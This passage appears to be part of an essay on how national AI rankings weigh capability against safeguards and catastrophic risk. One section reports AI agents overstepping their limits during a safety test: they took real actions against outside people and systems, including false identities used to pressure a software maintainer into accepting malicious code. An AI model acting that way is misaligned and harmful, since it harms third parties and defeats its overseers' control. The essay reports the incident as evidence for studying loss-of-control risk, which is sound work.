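A longer pause would show up in the scores. The table below illustrates this with Stanford's data for 2023, when American organisations made 61 notable models and Chinese organisations made 15. It assumes that at least one of the 36 countries made none, that no other country made more than 15, and that every other indicator stays the same.

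| American models in the year | American points from this indicator | Chinese points from this indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 122 | 3.67 | 0.45 |
| 61 (actual) | 3.67 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3.67 | 1.84 |
| 15 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 3.67 |

If the United States made no notable models, its total would fall by 3.67 points, from 70.06 to 66.39. China would then have the most. Because min-max normalisation gives 100 to the country with the most models, China's 15 models would score 100 on the indicator instead of 24.6. Its total would rise by about 2.8 points, from 40.17 to 42.94, even though it had built no more models. The American lead would shrink from 29.9 points to 23.4.

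The middle rows show that the United States could cut its output by three quarters, from 61 models to 15, without losing any points, because it would still share the maximum. Only other countries' scores would change. A country with five notable models would go from 8.2 to 33.3 on the indicator and gain 0.9 points overall. That is enough to change places further down the ranking, where less than 0.2 points separated the United Arab Emirates in fifth from France in sixth.

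The illustration understates how many points a complete stop would lose, since other indicators would fall too. Three of them count foundation models (large models that others adapt for many purposes), the datasets behind them and the applications that use them, and together they supply up to another 3.67 points. Investors would presumably leave as well. Even so, the United States would very likely keep first place, and a government's Stanford score would be a poor reason to decide against a pause.

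If every country halved or doubled its output of models, no score would change, because each country's output would stay in the same proportion to the leader's. A country would therefore lose points for slowing down alone, but not for slowing down in step with all the others. However, worldwide danger could also rise a great deal without changing any number in the table. For tracking catastrophic risk over time, I think this is a worse defect than the positive signs, and changing the signs would not fix it.

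### The defence that an index only describes

A good defense of these rankings is that a positive sign means "more", not "better". A table of arms exporters lists the largest exporter first without recommending the arms trade. Stanford's tool measures vibrancy, and 61 models represent more activity than 15, whatever the models do. On this view, the critics identify the signs correctly but misinterpret them, and anyone who wants to know about danger needs a different table.

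The reply is even stronger for most of the countries in the rankings. The chief executive's note in the 2025 Oxford Insights report separates "model makers", the handful of nations able to build cutting-edge AI, from "model takers", which manage its effects. Iida and colleagues report that Ethiopia set aside 1.13 billion birr, about 7.7 million dollars, for AI, and that its national AI institute is exploring uses in farming, health care and justice. Nobody seriously thinks that doubling this sum would bring a catastrophe closer, and it might improve many lives. It would be absurd to lower Ethiopia's score for adding computing power or investment. But the rankings add points at the same rate all the way from Ethiopia's level to America's, and the critics' argument applies only near the top of that range.

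The defence works only if the publishers keep to description, which they don't always do. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), Nestor Maslej, who managed the AI Index project, came close to making this defence when he explained that the team wanted claims about which countries lead to be based on facts. But a heading in the same announcement describes China as second "but falling behind", and the text uses the United Arab Emirates' investments as an example of how making AI a political priority can improve a country's vibrancy. The press release, Stanford HAI's *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*, refers to "global AI leadership rankings". Stanford HAI's *Global Vibrancy Tool*, the tool's web page, offers indicators to guide policy decisions and insights for "understanding and fostering AI development".

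The word "fostering" undermines the defence because it implies that the measure has a purpose beyond description, which is to help governments that want more AI activity. There is nothing wrong with making such a measure. Fattorini and colleagues also point out that the scores below the top three are so close that modest investments in AI capacity could shift the rankings substantially. This is arithmetically correct, but a minister could easily read it as advice to invest.

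Iida and colleagues call the Oxford Insights framework "normative", meaning that it sets out what governments should think about to be ready for AI. They add that good outcomes must not come at the expense of rights, social institutions or national security, and they criticise places where AI development focuses more on technological might and computing power than on what citizens need. But those concerns enter the index through other pillars, so more computing power still raises the infrastructure score. Since the index openly recommends what it measures, it is fair to ask its makers how much computing power is enough.

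A Chinese ranking has the same gap between its warnings and its scores. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state research body, works with Peking University on a yearly index of AI innovation that scores 46 countries on 41 indicators. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the launch of the 2026 edition, gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49. The indicators include data centres, influential machine learning models and venture capital, and an official at the institute described high-performance computing as one of China's weak points. The index report also warns that the rapid advance of frontier models is increasing the risk of harm spreading, and cites an 89 per cent rise in AI-driven cyberattacks in 2025. More models raise a country's score, while the warning appears separately as a trend for governments to deal with.

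Stanford's remaining answer is that people who disagree can change the weights. Vanessa Parli, the institute's director of research, said in the 2024 announcement that the team built in this flexibility because people have different views of what defines a country's standing in AI. This does help with the pause, because a user who sets the weight for notable models to zero removes the penalty for making fewer of them. However, the sliders don't go below zero, so a user who believes that the next, more powerful model makes everyone less safe can leave it out of the score but can't count it against the country that built it.

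## When strong capability makes up for weak safeguards

Oxford Insights and Stanford both score countries on safeguards as well as capability. But both use a weighted average, so a country that scores badly on safeguards can make up for it with higher scores elsewhere. This is how the invented country Norland ranked first despite having the fewest inspectors. The weights determine how easily a real country could do the same.

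### The exchange rate between pillars

Each extra point on a pillar raises the total by that pillar's weight. With the weights that reproduce the Oxford Insights scores, 20 more points on AI Infrastructure add 0.25 × 20, or 5, to a country's total. Another 20 points on Resilience add 0.10 × 20, or 2. Dividing the first weight by the second gives the exchange rate:

0.25 ÷ 0.10 = 2.5

One point on AI Infrastructure therefore offsets 2.5 points on Resilience, so a country that loses 20 points on Resilience can keep its total by gaining 8 on AI Infrastructure. Offsetting a 20-point loss on Governance takes 12 points on AI Infrastructure, because Governance has a larger weight than Resilience.

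A 20-point fall on Resilience lowers a country's overall score by 2 points wherever it starts, so a fall from 20 to 0 counts the same as one from 80 to 60. A country also doesn't need a minimum score on any pillar to rank first.

These rates compare points with points, but the money needed to gain a point can differ greatly from one score to another. Iida and colleagues report that India is investing almost 1.3 billion dollars in AI infrastructure over five years and has acquired 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. India scores 63.31 on AI Infrastructure. Writing a method for assessing AI risks costs a government very little by comparison, so a minister who wanted to raise the country's rank cheaply might well start with Resilience. Whether that would make anyone safer depends on which measures earn Resilience points.

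Letting a high score on one pillar offset a low score on another also fits poorly with the index makers' reasons for having the pillars. In Iida and colleagues' theory, a government has to build resilience in society if the spread of AI is to bring widespread benefits. Resilience is therefore a condition for benefiting from the other pillars, and more computing power can't replace it. Fattorini and colleagues describe the parts of vibrancy as reinforcing one another. They argue that responsible AI builds public trust, which in turn encourages regulation and markets friendlier to AI. An average can't represent either idea, because a point on one pillar adds the same amount whatever the country scores on the rest.

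### The United Arab Emirates and Austria

The corrected 2025 edition of the Oxford Insights index ranks the United Arab Emirates 19th and Austria 20th, although Austria scores much higher on Governance and Resilience. The pillar scores below come from Iida and colleagues. The totals and the last column are calculated using the inferred weights.

| Pillar | UAE | Austria | UAE minus Austria | Effect on the total |
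|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 73.00 | 66.00 | +7.00 | +0.70 |
| Governance | 72.50 | 87.00 | −14.50 | −2.18 |
| AI Infrastructure | 73.77 | 61.39 | +12.38 | +3.10 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 97.27 | 81.60 | +15.67 | +2.35 |
| Development and Diffusion | 57.34 | 58.06 | −0.72 | −0.18 |
| Resilience | 43.15 | 79.69 | −36.54 | −3.65 |
| Total | 69.86 | 69.72 | | +0.14 |

Austria leads the United Arab Emirates by more than 36 points on Resilience, which gives it a 3.65-point advantage in the total score. The Emirates make up most of that difference with a 12-point lead on AI Infrastructure.

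The Emirates lead Austria by only 0.14, so the order of the two countries means very little. If Resilience counted for 11 per cent instead of 10, and the other weights shrank in proportion, Austria would be ahead. With equal weights, Austria would lead by 72.3 to 69.5. The Emirates' place in the top 20 matters more, because about 80 countries score higher on Resilience, including Fiji and Libya.

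Such a lopsided result is rare near the top of the ranking. The lowest Resilience score among the top ten countries is the Netherlands' 66.61. Countries that can afford large computing centres can usually also afford officials to write plans and monitor risks, so those that score high in one area tend to score high in others. Under the formula, a country could reach the top ten with a very low Resilience score, but none did in 2025.

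### Taking the safeguards away

The United States scores high enough elsewhere that it would rank second even with a zero on Resilience, which is lower than any country's actual score (the lowest is Yemen's 7.46). Its total would fall from 88.37 to a calculated 80.54, about a quarter of a point behind France (80.81) and ahead of the United Kingdom (77.75).

That result depends heavily on the weights. If all six pillars counted equally, the same zero would cut the American total from 87.7 to 74.6 and drop the country from first place to 15th.

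Stanford's 2024 design lets strong capability make up for weak safeguards even more easily. The Responsible AI pillar contributes at most 5.71 points, so the United States would still score at least 64.35 with a zero on the pillar, compared with China's current total of 40.17. Even if China also got full marks on the pillar, its total could not exceed 45.88.

These hypothetical zeros test the formulas, and the United States actually does well on both pillars. It scores 78.28 on Resilience, and its researchers submitted more responsible AI papers to leading conferences in 2023 than those of any other country in Stanford's tool. If those scores showed that American developers had their systems under control, the hypothetical zeros would have little practical importance.

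### What earns the safeguard points

Stanford's Responsible AI pillar measures research activity by counting papers from six conferences. Two focus on the ethics and social effects of computing, and the other four cover AI or machine learning in general. A paper that proposes a better test for dangerous abilities adds to the count whether or not any company adopts the test. If a company runs such a test, finds a problem and delays a release, the count doesn't change unless somebody writes a paper about it. Large research communities also produce more papers on most subjects, so a high count partly reflects the capability that the rest of the index already rewards.

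Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that the pillar is incomplete. It is a reasonable first attempt to include research on responsible AI in an index of AI activity. But it is a poor measure of safeguards on frontier AI, and giving it more weight wouldn't make it a better one.

The safety items that Iida and colleagues discuss, such as safety institutes and commitments to monitor AI risks, concern what governments do. A government can satisfy them all without requiring any developer to submit a model for testing, report a dangerous capability or shut a system down. None of the six published pillar definitions mentions frontier developers, dangerous capabilities or a power to stop a system.

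Laws that bind developers may still affect the scores. The European Union's AI Act has applied rules to general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI, since August 2025. Iida and colleagues attribute Western European members' strength on Policy Capacity, Governance and Resilience to the bloc's AI legislation, though they describe the general-purpose rules as protecting transparency and copyright. Because the Act covers every member state, it can't explain why Denmark scores 90.01 on Resilience and Croatia 45.04. National plans, institutions and other measures must account for most of that gap.

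The American Governance score raises a similar doubt. Iida and colleagues quote a description of American AI policy as shifting to focus "less on ethical safeguards" and more on keeping a competitive edge. Yet the United States scores 82.50 on Governance. Although 26 countries score higher, that is a high score for a government whose policy is described that way.

### A quarter of the weight

Oxford Insights could fairly reply that the zero-Resilience calculation removes only one of the two pillars concerned with protecting the public. Governance and Resilience together make up a quarter of the total score. If the United States scored zero on both, its total would be about 68.2 and it would fall 24 places to 25th, between Italy and Switzerland. That drop would embarrass any government that cares about its rank, so it is wrong to claim that safeguards hardly count in this index.

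But only part of that quarter concerns catastrophic risk, and Iida and colleagues don't say how much each subject counts. If the four subjects in Resilience (social, economic, environmental and security risks) counted equally, security would be worth 2.5 points out of 100. Without those points, the United States would still score about 85.9, five points more than France.

If the index makers average the parts of a pillar, a strong part can also make up for a weak one within it. A government's good plan for the water that data centres use could then offset its lack of a plan for a pandemic made with the help of AI. A reader who checked the published Resilience score as well as the overall rank would still miss this.

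### Weights that follow the data

Stanford defends its low weight for Responsible AI by saying that the data are poor. Data quality is a common basis for setting weights. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a methodology for an index that compares how countries govern AI, describes how members of a core team divided 100 points among the first edition's pillars, using criteria that included policy relevance and data reliability. The index's latest report, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), also describes a penalty for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, which is applied to a country's final score separately from the average.

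The statistical argument for giving poor data less weight is sound. If six counts of conference papers made up half of the Stanford score, quirks in those counts would decide many countries' places. The argument works less well for Oxford Insights, which gives Policy Capacity the same 10 per cent weight as Resilience, although the existence of a national AI strategy is one of the easiest things to check. Data quality alone is therefore unlikely to explain why Resilience counts for so little.

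Data on the safety practices of frontier developers exist, but they cover companies rather than countries. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas for its *AI Safety Index* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI came top with a C+ overall, and Alibaba Cloud came last with a D−. Even the top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each got a D for Existential Safety, the area closest to catastrophic risk. The institute published a newer edition in July 2026, but the 2025 grades show that it is possible to collect this kind of information.

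Turning the grades into a national indicator would be awkward. The eight companies belong to American or Chinese groups, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Averaging the grades by the owner's country would give the United States 1.87 grade points and China 1.04, but the other 34 countries in Stanford's tool would have no score. Stanford gave a weight of zero to indicators that covered fewer than two fifths of its countries, so this one would not affect the ranking.

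That rule is sensible for most purposes, but it excludes good evidence on catastrophic risk because only a few countries have frontier developers to assess. France might need an entry for Mistral, its best-known developer of language models, but Fiji would probably have nothing to enter. Filling Fiji's blank with the median of the other countries, as Stanford does with missing values, would make no sense. Better data collection would help with the gaps in Stanford's paper counts, but it can't produce a frontier safety record for a country that has no frontier developers.

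### Who moves the sliders

Stanford's users can change the weight of each category with sliders, but a high score in one category can still make up for a low score in another. With both sliders at 10, one point on Research and Development makes up for exactly one point on Responsible AI. Users can make it harder for strong capability to offset weak safeguards, but they can't require a minimum score.

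Moving the slider may also do the opposite of what the user wants. Suppose someone who worries about American developers raises the weight on Responsible AI from 2 to 10, making it about 23 per cent of the score. The United States' total would rise from 70 to as much as 76, because it does so well on conference papers. China would draw roughly level only if it scored 100 on the pillar and the United States scored zero.

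Fattorini and colleagues encourage people to try their own weights in Stanford's tool, but give no figures on how many do. Public announcements suggest that people usually repeat the published rank. Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* opens with Egypt's first place in Africa and 51st in the world, then turns to its perfect score on Policy Capacity. TelecomLive's *India’s AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* contrasts India's 27th place in the Oxford Insights index with a place in the top three of Stanford's newer ranking, which at least shows readers that the choice of index matters. These examples don't show how many people change the weights, but anyone who learns of a ranking from a headline sees the result of the default weights.

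Oxford Insights has no sliders, but it publishes pillar scores and a public dataset. Some journalists use the pillar scores. Cruz opened a report on the Philippines' rise to 49th place by saying that the country had scored low on infrastructure and resilience, a warning that readers couldn't get from the total score alone. But those were the December scores, and in the corrected edition the Philippines ranks 43rd and scores 58.17 on Resilience, slightly more than Saudi Arabia and 15 points more than the United Arab Emirates.

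## Whether a high score can go with greater catastrophic risk

A country can rank high with weak safeguards because of the way index makers average its scores. Whether the countries at the top are also more dangerous is a question about laboratories and governments, and no formula can answer it. The criticism of the rankings contains three claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

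1. Catastrophic risk from AI arises mainly in countries that rank high.
2. When a country's score rises, the risk from its AI rises too.
3. The rankings cause countries to raise their scores, and so add to the risk.

Evidence about AI systems can't settle whether rankings cause the rise, because that depends on how governments react to rankings. The other two claims, that dangerous AI systems come from high-scoring countries and that raising a country's score makes people less safe, are easy to confuse. Every dangerous system could come from a high-scoring country even if raising the score made nobody less safe, just as many people die in hospitals but building another hospital doesn't usually raise the death rate.

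### Hazard, exposure and coping capacity

People who study floods and earthquakes split risk into parts that can vary independently. The World Bank defines a hazard as a physical event that might happen and harm people, exposure as the presence of people in places the event could affect, and vulnerability as how prone those people are to suffer or fail to cope. An earthquake under an empty desert is a large hazard with almost no exposure, so the risk is small.

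INFORM, a risk index for humanitarian organisations that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre hosts, scores countries on three such parts and multiplies them:

risk = (hazard and exposure)^(1/3) × (vulnerability)^(1/3) × (lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

This is a geometric average, as in the OECD handbook's example. If any of the three parts is zero, the risk is zero too. For example, a cyclone does no harm where nobody lives or, in theory, where a country copes perfectly.

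For AI, the hazard is the building and use of dangerous systems. Exposure covers the people and computers those systems could reach, and a hospital that runs old software is an example of vulnerability. Coping capacity is the ability to prevent, detect, contain and recover from harm. INFORM divides it into institutions, such as programmes for preparation and early warning, and infrastructure for emergency response. A public body that tests AI models would count as an institution, and a factory that can quickly make a new vaccine would count as infrastructure.

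The scheme fits AI less well than it fits earthquakes, because a government with the right powers can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model but can't prevent an earthquake. Some coping capacity therefore lowers the hazard itself, and it works best in the country where the developer is based.

The usual ranking indicators also measure resources that can either raise or lower risk. A large computing cluster can train a more dangerous model or test an existing one, and an engineer who knows how to do one usually knows a lot about the other. We therefore can't tell whether a country's risk is high just from how much computing power and talent it has.

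### Where frontier AI is built

Good evidence supports the claim about location. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* counts notable models by place, using data from the research group Epoch AI as of 22 April 2026. The last column of the table below gives each place's rank in the corrected Oxford Insights index.

| Place | Notable AI models in 2025 | Oxford Insights rank, 2025 |
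|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 1 |
| China | 35 | 8 |
| South Korea | 8 | 5 |
| France | 1 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 3 |
| Singapore | 1 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 12 |
| Hong Kong | 1 | not ranked |

The United States and China account for 94 of the 107 entries, or 88 per cent. There are more entries than models because a model with authors in two countries counts for both. Companies alone made 91 per cent of the models, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 45 of the 102. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

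These counts are only a rough guide to hazard. Epoch AI picks models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations, and many of these pose no catastrophic risk. Multinational companies are also hard to assign to a single country. Google, whose AI laboratory is based in London, had 14 notable models in 2025, yet the United Kingdom has only one entry.

Even so, every ranked country in the table is in the Oxford Insights top 12, so countries that build frontier AI rank high. But a country can also rank high without building any. French and British entries account for all of Europe's notable models in 2025, so Germany, which ranks sixth, had none. The Netherlands, Norway and Denmark, which are also in the top 12, had none either.

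TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan, which ranks only 31st. An accident or a war there would slow frontier AI more than anything that happens in most of the top 20 countries.

Adoption tends to be higher in countries that are not at the frontier of AI development. Estonia has the world's highest Public Sector Adoption score, 99.63, but produced no notable models in 2025. China produced 35 notable models that year and has the lowest Public Sector Adoption score in the top ten. Stanford HAI puts the general population's use of generative AI at 64 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 61 per cent in Singapore, but only 28.3 per cent in the United States, which ranks 24th.

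The same data give even less support to the claim that a rising score means rising risk. Stanford's count of notable models fell in every major region in 2025, although the models became more capable and the computing power used to train them kept growing. The gap in scores between countries is also misleading. In November 2025, China's vibrancy score was less than half the American one, but four months later the best American model led the best Chinese model by just 2.7 per cent on performance. If danger depends on what the best model can do, the two countries were creating similar levels of danger despite their very different scores.

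### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, a safety test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies what advanced models can do, led to attacks on people unconnected with it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, the institute had given AI agents, which are models that work through many steps without help, the task of finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. Staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. They left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and they switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. Both choices were common in tests of this kind.

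In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of affected runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the volunteer who decided which changes to accept, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it judged that several cases came close and that harm was avoided because a person was careful, not because of a technical barrier.

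Poor instructions explain part of this. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up led the agent to believe that it couldn't finish the task without going beyond the exercise. But agents also went beyond it when they had everything they needed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

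Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly.

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, but they matter for catastrophic risk because they involve a capable system pursuing a goal against people's interests, a small version of the loss of control that researchers worry about. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) argues that such failures matter beyond testing because people increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks.

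The incidents fit the claim about location, since American companies made the models and the best-documented test took place in Britain, which ranks third. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because outsiders learn about an incident only if somebody notices and publishes it, and the countries with the best testers also have some of the highest scores. A developer that never searched its records would have no incidents to report. The list therefore shows that the hazard exists in high-ranked countries, but not that it is absent elsewhere.

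### Compute and skilled people on both sides

The British test also shows how much oversight depends on the things the rankings reward. The institute needed isolated computers to run the agents on, security staff who noticed unusual traffic leaving the building's systems, and experts who could read the records afterwards using automated scanning. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A country without skilled people and computing power couldn't have done any of this. Companies need these resources too. To look for further incidents, Anthropic used a large amount of computing power to search about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and have Claude review the 9.2 million that the first search flagged.

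Testing can also increase the danger. The agents reached the public through a government safety institute that had switched off the filters to measure what the models could do. The attacks started on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a run, which should improve the balance between the benefits and risks of testing. But simply counting testing institutes overstates how much coping capacity they add if their own precautions are weak.

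*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its systems more capable, and research that makes them safer. Danger comes from "state hazard", which builds up with every month that a system of a given ability is in use, and "step hazard", which comes with each advance to a stronger system. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. It therefore helps only if the company uses the extra time to make its systems safer.

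In Gan's main scenario, a company at full speed spends half its computing power on capability and 5 per cent on safety, and the chance of catastrophe over 18 months is 75 per cent. The company could instead put everything into safety first and follow the original development path later. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can match the original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. This plan cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent, even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service.

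An index that counts computing power would give the two companies' countries the same points. The difference between 75 and 8 per cent comes from how the companies use their machines, which none of the three main rankings measures.

The percentages are illustrative. Gan took them from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In the scenario, halving the hazard takes 2.9 months of safety research using all the company's computing power, and the final model needs almost six halvings. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can keep the monthly danger under the limit without delaying development by more than a year, and more computing power is a much weaker defence.

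### Whether richer societies buy more safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a more general reason to doubt that progress adds to danger. It models a civilisation that could destroy itself with technology, and finds that faster progress usually improves its chance of surviving in the long run.

Part of the argument is that if each level of technology carries its own yearly chance of catastrophe, a civilisation that moves faster spends fewer years exposed to each one. If the yearly chance never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, so moving faster doesn't make it more likely.

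The other part is about wealth. Let A stand for the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and x for the share of that amount they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then:

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

In the paper's worked example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share, the hazard doubles. If they keep consuming the same amount, the share they consume, x, falls by half and the hazard becomes 2 × ¼, half its original level. A society that puts its growth into safety can become safer even as its technology becomes more dangerous.

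How much a planner spends on safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. While people are poor, a little more income helps them a lot, so the planner accepts the danger. Once they are rich, another luxury adds little and they have more to lose, so the planner spends heavily on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a shape economists call a Kuznets curve. Long-run survival is possible in this model only if the value of extra consumption fades fast enough (a parameter γ has to be above 1, and the example uses 1.5).

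In the example, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall around 2049. The chance of surviving indefinitely is 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the example's values to make the curve easy to see, so the date is an assumption rather than a forecast.

According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that consumption drove the risk in a 2020 version of the model, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. The 2024 version addresses this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology.

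Other conditions are harder to meet for AI rankings. The result concerns an acceleration of all technology together, including vaccines, disease detection and defences against hacking, whereas a country climbs an AI index by advancing AI in particular. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of how speeding up dangerous technology alone can make catastrophe certain. Safety tools improve at a fixed pace, so that the hazard equals the level of dangerous technology divided by the square of time. If the technology grows with the square root of time, total hazard stays finite and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, a catastrophe is certain.

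Their result is also weaker when the danger comes from developing a new technology rather than having it. Faster progress can then raise the total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on whether doing many risky experiments at once is worse than doing them one after another. The danger from training a frontier model is partly of this kind, since nobody knows a new system's properties in advance.

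The Kuznets curve's most important assumption is that somebody sets safety policy well on behalf of everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn the result. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, Carl Shulman argued that fear of falling behind a rival can make states spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that the curve can fail if countries don't coordinate, or if early AI systems lock in the wrong values. Stanford HAI describes the United States, the richest frontier country, as having moved towards deregulation in 2025, which gives little reassurance that the assumption holds there.

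*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a newer version of the model, makes the more limited claim that some rate of technological growth minimises risk, and that this rate is usually positive and may be high. Slower growth sacrifices both wealth and safety, while faster growth may trade safety for wealth. The model gives good reason to reject the idea that all progress is dangerous, but it doesn't show whether frontier AI is advancing faster or slower than the rate that minimises risk.

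### What the Oxford Insights scores can show

If stronger AI industries came with weaker protection, the Oxford Insights data might reveal it. Development and Diffusion is the pillar closest to a country's strength in AI, and Resilience is the closest to coping capacity. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (they rise in perfect step). Calculated from the pillar scores that Iida and colleagues publish, the results are:

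| Countries included | Correlation between Development and Diffusion and Resilience |
|---|---|
| All 195 | 0.83 |
| Top 20 | 0.34 |
| Top 20 without the United Arab Emirates | 0.26 |
| Top 20 without the United States | 0.41 |

Worldwide, countries with strong AI industries also tend to score high on Resilience, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a simple version of the criticism were right. This doesn't show that AI development makes countries more resilient, because wealth could produce the same pattern. Rich countries can pay for universities and start-ups as well as regulators and security agencies.

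A short calculation shows how much wealth could explain. Suppose that national income had the same correlation, w, with each of the two pillars. The correlation that remains after allowing for income would be:

(0.83 − w²) ÷ (1 − w²)

The remaining correlation would be 0.53 if w were 0.8, but only about 0.1 if w were 0.9. Both values of w are plausible for scores that depend so heavily on what a country can afford, so the two pillars could have a correlation of 0.83 with almost no direct link between them.

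Limiting the comparison to the top 20 removes much of the difference in wealth, but leaves so few countries that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.12 to 0.68, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one. Choosing countries by their total score also pushes the correlation down, even if the two pillars have no effect on each other, because a country with a weaker AI industry needs high marks elsewhere, perhaps on Resilience, to make the top 20.

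The countries that matter most for frontier AI are too few for a statistical test. The United States scores higher than China on both pillars, so the correlation between the pillars is exactly 1, as it would be for any two countries where one leads on both. Adding South Korea, which has a lower score for its AI industry and a higher one for Resilience, reverses the correlation to −0.69. The scores also can't be compared with actual catastrophes, because no AI catastrophe has happened. More years of data would help with smaller harms, but waiting for enough catastrophes to run a statistical test is not acceptable.

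### Four invented countries

A calculation with invented countries can show what a score would miss even if the data were perfect. Suppose that hazard rises in step with AI capability, as the critics assume, and that an index gives capability 75 per cent of the weight and coping capacity 25 per cent, which is the combined share of Governance and Resilience in the Oxford Insights index. Suppose also that exposure and vulnerability are the same everywhere, so they drop out of the INFORM formula. Risk is then the square root of the product of hazard and lack of coping capacity.

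| Country | Hazard (0–10) | Lack of coping capacity (0–10) | Index score (0–100) | Risk from its own AI | Risk to its residents if harm crosses borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldera | 9 | 2 | 87.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Borvia | 9 | 7 | 75.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Cestia | 2 | 2 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Dorvania | 2 | 7 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 7.9 |

Borvia has the second-highest score and the most dangerous AI. Cestia ranks third and has the safest AI. Aldera ranks first and has good safeguards. It still poses more risk than Dorvania, which ranks last, but much less than Borvia. A country with a high score can therefore pose high or moderate risk, and the score alone doesn't show which.

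A higher score can go with more or less danger, depending on how a country raises it. Suppose that Borvia's score rises by 7.5 points, to 82.5. If Borvia did this by increasing its capability from 9 to 10, the risk from its AI would rise from 7.9 to 8.4. If it instead cut its lack of coping capacity from 7 to 4, the risk would fall to 6.0.

It is hard to say whether the United States is more like Aldera or Borvia. Its high Resilience score suggests that it is more like Aldera, but the Future of Life Institute's D grades for existential safety suggest that it is more like Borvia. The grades are more relevant evidence because they assess the companies that build frontier models.

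The last column of the table shows the risk each country bears rather than the risk it creates. It is based on the assumption that a disaster in Aldera or Borvia could reach everyone, so all four countries face a hazard of 9. Cestia's residents are then in as much danger as Aldera's, and Dorvania's are in as much danger as Borvia's, although neither Cestia nor Dorvania builds anything very dangerous. A "national risk score" could mean either column, and the two rank the countries differently.

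Dorvania could improve its hospitals and computer security, which would protect its own residents but would not address the source of the danger. Borvia could give inspectors the power to stop a dangerous model before release, which would protect people in all four countries. An index that scored each country only on the safety of its own residents would give Borvia no credit for protecting people in the other three.

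## How governments respond to being ranked

The best evidence on whether rankings push officials to raise their countries' scores comes from rankings of other things. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. Their *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) explains how measurement changes behaviour, an effect called reactivity.

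"Rankings and Reactivity", a study of law school rankings, describes two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a school slips a few places for trivial reasons, strong applicants choose a higher-ranked school, and the first school becomes weaker, as its rank had implied. The other is commensuration, which means measuring different qualities on one scale. A school known for training public defenders and a school known for tax law are scored on the same scale, and deans start to think about whatever changes their school's position on it.

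Schools shifted money towards what the magazine counted and changed how staff spent their time. They also gamed the figures. Some moved applicants with low test scores into part-time programmes, because the magazine left part-time students out of its averages.

Investment accounts for about 12 points of the score in Stanford's 2024 design, so if a high rank attracted investors, their money would raise the country's next score.

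### Putting countries on a list

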